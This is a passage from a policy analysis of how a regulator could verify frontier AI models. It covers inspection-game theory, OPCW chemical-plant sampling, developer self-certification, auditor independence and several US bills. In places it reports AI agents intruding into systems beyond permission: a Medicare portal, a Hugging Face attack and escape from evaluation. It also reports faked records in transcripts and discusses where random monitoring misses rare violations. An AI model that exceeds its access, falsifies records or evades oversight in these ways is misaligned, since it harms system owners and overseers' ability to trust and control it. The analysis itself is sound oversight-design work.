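3. Once the rate falls below G ÷ F, cheating pays again.

The only stable outcome is for the custodian and the developer both to act at random. The custodian inspects at a rate of G ÷ F, which is 35% if the developer gains 210 million euros by cheating (G) and the fine is 600 million (F). The developer cheats at a rate of c ÷ H, which is 1% if an inspection costs 1 million (c) and a missed violation does 100 million in damage (H).

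In theory, the size of the fine does not affect how often the developer cheats. If the legislature doubles it, the custodian inspects half as often and cheating continues at 1%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments on it. In those experiments, higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. Raising fines is therefore worthwhile, though a custodian may use them as an excuse to inspect less.

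A legislature can avoid the problem by fixing the inspection rate in advance. At 40%, cheating for a gain of 210 million no longer pays, and the custodian cannot cut back on inspections when developers comply. In a talk announced by MS2Discovery, a research institute in Canada, von Stengel described how an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, as long as it has inspections left. A custodian that uses the last of its 14 inspections in September leaves developers free to cheat until January. It would do better to select each run independently with the same probability, so that every run has the same chance of inspection throughout the year.

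### Developers who do not know they have a dangerous model

The theory assumes that violations are deliberate. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) states explicitly that the potential illegal action is carried out strategically. But Step 1 of the argument concerns developers who do not know what their model can do, and a fine cannot deter a developer from something it doesn't know it is doing.

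Suppose that three of the five dangerous runs come from developers that knowingly skipped their tests and two from developers that were taken by surprise. Heavy penalties might eliminate the first three. The custodian's 14 inspections would then have a 58% chance of finding at least one of the other two, compared with a 90% chance of finding at least one of the original five. The year would be safer, but penalties cannot deter the remaining dangerous runs, and sampling is less likely to find any of them because there are fewer.

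A legislature could punish a developer for not reporting a dangerous model even if the developer didn't know it was dangerous. A firm that saw a 5% chance that its model was over the threshold would then expect to lose 0.05 × 0.35 × 600 million, or about 10 million euros, which would pay for a lot of testing. If the penalty applied only to known dangers, the firm would have a reason not to test. But the stricter rule also punishes careful firms for bad luck, and it does nothing about abilities that the best available tests miss.

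Random inspection is better suited to duties that developers know they have, such as declaring runs, keeping logs and reporting test results honestly.

### How inspectors choose among 4,441 chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already uses random inspection on an industry that is mostly harmless. The treaty's three schedules list the chemicals of most concern. Factories that make ordinary organic chemicals might also be able to make weapons ingredients, so the treaty also covers "other chemical production facilities". Part IX of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires countries to declare every site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. For chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons, the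 threshold is 30 tonnes per plant.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. OPCW (2025) reported these figures for 2024:

| Facilities | Open to inspection | Inspected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (little or no peaceful use) | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 (some legitimate uses) | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 (significant legitimate uses, made in bulk) | 374 | 10 | 3% |
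| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At that rate, visiting every plant in the last row once would take 32 years. Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, describe how the OPCW chose among these plants:

1. It scored each plant for relevance, using factors such as the number of production units, the volume and type of product, and the presence of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.
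2. It divided each country's never-inspected plants into three equal pools by score.
3. It reserved 20% of the year's inspections for plants that inspectors had already visited.
4. It drew the rest at random, 85% from the most relevant pool, 10% from the middle and 5% from the least relevant.

Staff checked the data and froze it before the head of the organisation ran the program that drew the plants, so nobody could add or remove a plant after seeing the result. An older method first chose a country, with equal chances for each, and then a plant within it, so a plant in a country with three plants was far more likely to get a visit than one in a country with 300.

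The weighting has worked only partly. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), high-scoring plants made up 22% of the plants open to inspection but 40% of the inspections planned for 2022. Within the most relevant pool, however, the score had little or no effect. Low-scoring plants were 14% of that pool but 25% of the plants chosen from it. Inspections also sometimes go where the risk is lower because the OPCW aims to inspect at least half of the countries with eligible plants each year and the treaty limits the number of visits to any one country.

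Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in any of the 200 industry inspections of 2024. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led to a request for more information in the country's declarations. Even if an inspection always exposed a violation, 137 clean visits would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with about 95 offending plants among the 4,441. The true number is probably lower, since the draw favours riskier plants. But the visits are weak tests, because the treaty limits them to 24 hours and inspectors took chemical samples for analysis in only six of the 200.

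The inspection rate has also varied with events and budgets. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. During the pandemic, inspectors reached only 38 of the 162 "other" plants in the plan for 2021 (OPCW, 2022). By the deterrence formula, penalties would have had to be more than four times as large to make up for that. In March 2026, the UK government was still calling for a return to 241 inspections a year (*Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026).

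### Drawing the sample for AI

An AI custodian could use the same weighting. Suppose that 10 of the 40 runs look risky, because of their size or heavy training on hacking tasks, and the custodian inspects all 10 and 4 of the other 30. If a single dangerous run has an 80% chance of being among the 10, the custodian finds it 83% of the time, compared with 35% if it picked 14 runs at random.

If the risk score does not predict which run is dangerous, the weighted draw still finds the dangerous run 35% of the time. But developers can learn what earns a low score. A run outside the top group has only a 13% chance of inspection, which cuts the expected fine in the example from 210 million euros to 80 million. The inspection rate for low-scoring runs therefore needs a minimum.

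*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits within AI companies, recommends giving auditors wide discretion to pick work that is important, new or short of human review, but choosing some of the work at random or spreading some audits evenly across departments, because otherwise nobody could track trends. Discretion is more worrying in a government authority, because an official could use inspections to punish a company. An official could not do this with runs drawn by a public procedure, so a statute could limit the share of inspections that the custodian picks itself.

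The custodian can also sample within a run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a way for customers to check that an AI company did the fine-tuning or inference they paid for, by verifying some blocks of the computation. Checking 10 of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of exposing the company if it has tampered with 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if it has tampered with one.

In the logs from the 2026 incidents, a random sample would also probably catch a common problem but miss a rare one. METR found faked records in 7% of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and at that rate, reading 42 transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing a case. Anthropic's full search of its evaluation logs found six break-ins, but a 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of them. Where the custodian knows what to look for, automated search of every log makes more sense than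 a sample, and people can read a random selection of the rest.

Comparing random earlier checkpoints with the finished model is mainly useful for catching a developer that submits a less dangerous version than the one it uses. Testing the finished model is the better way to find an ability that appears halfway through training, since the ability is usually still there at the end.

The authority could check a run with less work by repeating only some of the developer's own tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), a paper on automating bias audits of hiring software under a New York City law, proposes a similar check because auditors depend on data from the company they audit. Regulators would fully re-evaluate a small percentage of audited systems, running each one together with its developer and auditor. If a frontier developer had falsified 10%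 of the answers in a large test, repeating 22 randomly chosen questions would catch at least one false answer about 90% of the time. This checks whether the developer reported its results honestly, but not whether it tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

### A sample needs a complete list

An undeclared run cannot be selected for inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks, checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

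The chemical inspectors have had trouble with the second task. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of the weapons it had declared. But OPCW's *Background document prepared by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports that they could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and that the former government had continually tried to mislead them. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six warfare agents. OPCW (2026) reported that a sample from a site its experts visited in August 2025, after the government's fall, contained a chemical warfare agent. Randomly inspecting sites from Syria's original list could not have covered the ones it left out.

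Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" in any other, including at undeclared sites, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No member has ever asked for one. If an AI authority could visit undeclared sites only at a government's request, that power might also go unused.

Comparing two parties' records is another way to find gaps. In 2024, the OPCW compared exporters' and importers' declarations of 807 large chemical transfers, and 567 did not match. An AI authority could similarly compare developers' declarations with the records of chip sellers and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators keep a registry of the work their chips do and show that any unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run.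 A trusted data centre would also repeat parts of a declared job to confirm that it took place.

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million of them, or 8%. An operator that accounts for 98% of the year's chip-hours has therefore shown that no hidden run of that size took place there, though a developer could still have split one among several data centres.

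Fine-tuning is much easier to hide because it needs little computing. A fine-tuning run that used 1% of the computing of a 10^26 run would take less than 0.1% of this data centre's chip-hours for the year. A registry of large runs would therefore cover new models well but the enhancements made to them poorly.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if data centres produced verifiable records of their training runs, governments could check that every public model matched one. A public model with no match would expose a hidden run. If every public model matched, a large hidden run would be unlikely, though a developer could still have trained one and not released its model, as OpenAI did not release the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

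Keeping such a list would give the custodian a wider view than inspection does. Britain's authority for the chemical treaty collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. That is more than the number of industry inspections the OPCW carries out worldwide. To rule out a hidden training run, an AI custodian would need records of everything else that large data centres do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes checks on declared non-AI work, since a developer could declare a training run as something else, such as a weather simulation. A custodian that tested only 14 models a year might therefore still need reports from companies that train no models.

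## Certification by developers, and outside checks on it

Under screening and random inspection, the custodian does the testing. Under self-certification, each developer tests its own models and declares that they are below the threshold. The custodian only has to collect the declarations and punish false ones. In the example with 48 new models and 240 tests a year, the custodian would run no tests.

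Governments have already moved in this direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will identify and handle severe risks.

### What developers declare, and to whom

A safety framework covers all of a company's models. Results for a particular model usually appear in its system card, which the developer publishes at release. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 is a declaration of this kind. Companies began publishing both documents voluntarily, and some laws now require similar declarations.

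| | What the developer declares | Who receives it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks, that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, and serious incidents within 15 days | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
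| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three fines can apply to false statements as well as missing ones.

The European rule is the closest to a formal certificate. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can submit arguments that its model is an exception. This is in effect an inability argument. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

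California's law relies more on public disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, partly to give legislators a basis for later rules. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about every 17 hours.

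Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three states' laws all concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The case for trusting developers

A developer has every checkpoint of its model, the training logs and any version without refusal training, while outside evaluators often get too little time and access. Developers also employ many of the people who know how to get the most out of their models. OpenAI, for example, rebuilt its cyber benchmark for Astra and published the results within 25 days of announcing its first doubts. The US centre is much smaller and could hardly have done the same.

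Self-certification is also fast, because a company can test a checkpoint the day it is produced without sending it anywhere. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Developer certification also suits a narrow mandate. Of the five powers an inspector might acquire, the custodian would need only a limited form of disclosure. It would hold no models and have no companies waiting for its decision, so an official who wanted to pressure a developer would have less leverage. If developers were competent and honest, this would be the best of the three alternatives to testing everything.

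### True statements about weak tests

A developer can mislead a custodian without lying by testing a model too few times. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate on a simulated attack and a model's true rate is 10%. A developer that makes only five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing no successes, in which case it can truthfully declare that the model failed every time. With 30 attempts, the chance of seeing no successes falls to 4%.

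Under California's rule, a prosecutor would have to show that five attempts were so few that the declaration was misleading and unreasonable, which is difficult if nobody has set the number in advance. The company also has a reason not to make 30 attempts, since a success could delay the launch. Even without intending to deceive, a team under pressure to release can easily convince itself that the short test was enough.

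The frameworks leave plenty of room for this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached 52%. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company may behave better than its document, but a court or custodian could hold it only to what the document promises.

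Developer certification is particularly weak at catching later enhancement, because only retests at fixed intervals are sure to detect the effect of better scaffolding around an unchanged model. Of the six policies described earlier, those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon tied new tests mainly to changes in the model or its performance. Under those rules, a declaration could stay in force for years while the scaffolding improved.

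### What the developer has not noticed

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of that delay. Deadlines usually run from when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI learned of this one at least 44 days after the intrusion. The report came between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut that second period to three days. During the first 44 days, an honest declaration from OpenAI would have omitted the intrusion because the company didn't know about it, and a fine for false statements does nothing to prevent that kind of error.

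It is also unclear whether the state laws would have required a report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the laws' definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, except when a model deceives its own developer. An agent that gets into a government system but causes no such harm could fall outside these definitions.

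A federal bill has a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, but only if it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involved a system that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack, which came to light two days before the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A custodian that relies on declarations has to define incidents by what the model did, regardless of whether anyone was hurt or what the company was doing with the model at the time.

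### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' own engineers do much of the certification work on its behalf, for the same reasons of access, skill and speed. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, which the agency certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

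Some of what went wrong was honest error. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. But in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

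MCAS also became more powerful after its first safety analysis, as a model can after its evaluation. The most it could move the horizontal tail in one activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements about the system's wider use. Those officials had left MCAS out of their report.

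Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the act, the FAA approves the individuals who act for it inside a manufacturer, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and supervisors who interfere with those individuals face penalties. But an expert panel set up by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new structure, though better, still left room for retaliation, particularly through pay.

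The FAA was in a stronger position than an AI custodian would be. It had detailed standards for what to test, the power to withhold a certificate, and the power to ground planes already in service, which it used in March 2019. An AI custodian that accepted developers' declarations would rely on tests that experts still dispute, and it could not withdraw an open-weight model after release. The precedent therefore supports delegation only where the regulator has its own access to the company's staff and records.

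### Who hires the auditor

The usual response to these failures is to have an independent verifier, separate from both the developer and the custodian, check the developer's claims. The verifier can help only if it sees enough to find problems and is free to report them. Both conditions depend on who chooses the verifier and who pays it.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies do the hiring. CNA reports that officials met in early December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and announced these dates:

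- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety;
- by the same day, it announces a process for controls meant to stop models getting into systems in unexpected ways;
- by 31 January 2027, it has minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board meets to review compliance.

The auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, so some may have little to audit against in January. The accord is also voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). CNA's list of dates includes no duty to publish an auditor's findings or to hold back a model because of them. The audits are a worthwhile check for the companies' boards, but the custodian could not rely on them.

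*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditor, paid it a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

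Measuring smoke is much simpler than testing for cyber capability, but the incentive is the same. A custodian could apply all of the experiment's changes to AI by assigning the verifiers, collecting the fees itself and re-running a sample of their tests.

Letting developers choose their verifier creates a second problem even if every verifier is honest, because honest verifiers sometimes disagree. Suppose five verifiers are available and each would independently flag a borderline model 80% of the time. The chance that at least one would clear it is 67%. A developer that can ask around before signing a contract therefore has a good chance of finding a verifier that would clear the model.

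California legislators have tried to regulate those who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

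A legal defence of this kind gives developers a reason to seek certification without requiring it, but it also rewards them for finding the most lenient certifier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give the other obligations consequences. On that view, a certificate should count as evidence in a developer's favour but not decide the case.

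### Evaluators inside the company

Verifiers who visit once a year see what the company has prepared, and the alternative is to station them inside. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators and that Sam Altman had pledged to match him. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that Congress should require every company to have them.

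An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in late May could have seen the warning signs in the training logs six weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face. But an OpenAI team had already noticed those signs, so the evaluator would have helped only if they had recognised the danger and could report it to someone able to act.

Long contact can also make inspectors sympathetic to the companies they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and lets each stay at one site for at most seven years. An evaluator at an AI company has a stronger incentive to favor the company, because it could offer them a job at several times the salary. If the evaluator is there by invitation, the company can also ask them to leave, which is the main reason to put the arrangement into law.

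### What a bad finding sets off

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, had the most detailed public design for outside checks. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Size | Outside check | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that trains a model above 10^26 operations | No minimum | None | It publishes a report on each new model and reports serious incidents |
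| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework | The company publishes a redacted report and sends it to the regulator, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, over 36 months | A licensed verifier that assesses whether its precautions are adequate | The verifier reports any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |

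The yearly audit checks whether the company did what it promised. A company that promised little in its framework can pass with weak tests. The licensed verifier judges whether the precautions are good enough, which is more useful, and can see unredacted records at any time.

Both upper levels require high revenue as well as high spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion but had no revenue would not need an audit, though its models might be as capable as anyone's. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also covers only foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data and designed for general use. It would therefore not cover a specialised biological model, however much compute its developer used.

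The developer hires its own auditor or verifier. The bill forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry before they get a licence. These rules can't fully remove dependence in such a small market. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If five verifiers were licensed, each would have one client on average, and a verifier with only one client would lose its business if that client left.

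The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if, for example, the verifier's methods have become obsolete or models it has verified turn out to have inadequate precautions. In the second case, the verifier keeps its licence if it had identified the fault and the developer failed to fix it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers that are held accountable for real-world outcomes will keep up with the technology better than a testing method written into statute.

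When a harm is rare, real-world outcomes take a long time to show which verifiers are lax. If a lax verifier allows a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, it still has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. Its safety record would then look as good as that of a strict competitor that charges more and finds more faults. The government would have to judge whether precautions were adequate before anything went wrong, and it needs its own testers to do that.

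A serious fault that poses no imminent danger is harder to deal with. The bill relies on the verifier to recommend corrections, backed by fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Anthropic circulated a narrower draft in the autumn. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could then block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model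 escaping its developer's control.

That is close to the mandate of a narrow custodian, with a court enforcing its limits. But a judge must be convinced that harm is near, and tests near the frontier often fail to provide the evidence for that. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, because other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model.

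### Three bills at the end of 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan had revised FRONTIER in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to block dangerous models.

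| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What is covered | In the July text, general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger developers | Advanced models, before release | Frontier models, before internal use as well as release |
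| Who can block a release | In the July text, the Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | The government, which must approve each release | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

By the earlier test, the July version of FRONTIER does not require a licence, because a developer can proceed if the government does nothing. A provisional order to stop lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Under MONITOR the developer has to wait for approval, so the bill is a licensing law even though private bodies do the checking. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalising the administration's current practice.

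SAFE gives the custodian the most direct view of models, because its evaluators would see them before the company's own staff used them. That early review might have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, although the model was still in training and evaluation when it broke out. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power to stop a model as targeted at serious and immediate danger.

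Most of SAFE's rules would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon for cyber tasks would grow about 14-fold in that period. The delay also has a practical cause, because the government would first have to find evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a testing requirement is only as effective as the agency's ability to keep pace with every frontier release. Because there are about five laboratories to cover, it thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

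### Whether a custodian of verifiers stays narrow

A custodian that licenses verifiers deals with fewer organisations and never has to hold a model. An official who dislikes a company can't lose its file or delay its test result, which is a real gain against step 5 of the argument.

These powers still exist, but the verifier now holds some of them. The July text of FRONTIER gives the verifier the powers over submission and disclosure. It also requires a firm applying for a verifier's licence to explain how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, which gives a private firm the power to set conditions. The government can still shape what developers have to do, because it licenses the verifier and approves every element of its plan, including its benchmarks and methods.

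The standard that verifiers apply matters as much. FRONTIER's test is whether a model's precautions are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier therefore has to estimate the model's benefits in medicine, software and every other field before deciding whether its hacking ability is acceptable, even though the examination was supposed to concern only a few dangers. Two models with the same dangerous capability could get different verdicts because one is more useful. A fixed threshold for each dangerous capability would keep the verifier's work narrower, although it would sometimes hold back a model that does more good than harm.

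FRONTIER does include limits. The regulator may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so its rules can only reduce the number of developers covered. However, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss more models as training becomes more efficient, and only Congress could lower it. The July text also made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still have cut off Fable 5 by citing export policy instead of catastrophic risk, so a legislature that wanted to prevent that would also have to limit the use of export controls.

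SAFE moves furthest from a narrow mandate, only partly because of its choice of testers. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the regulator make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into frontier models. Another would let it require meaningful human oversight, which they read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These powers concern how fast the whole field moves, and a custodian could have or lack them regardless of how much testing it does itself.
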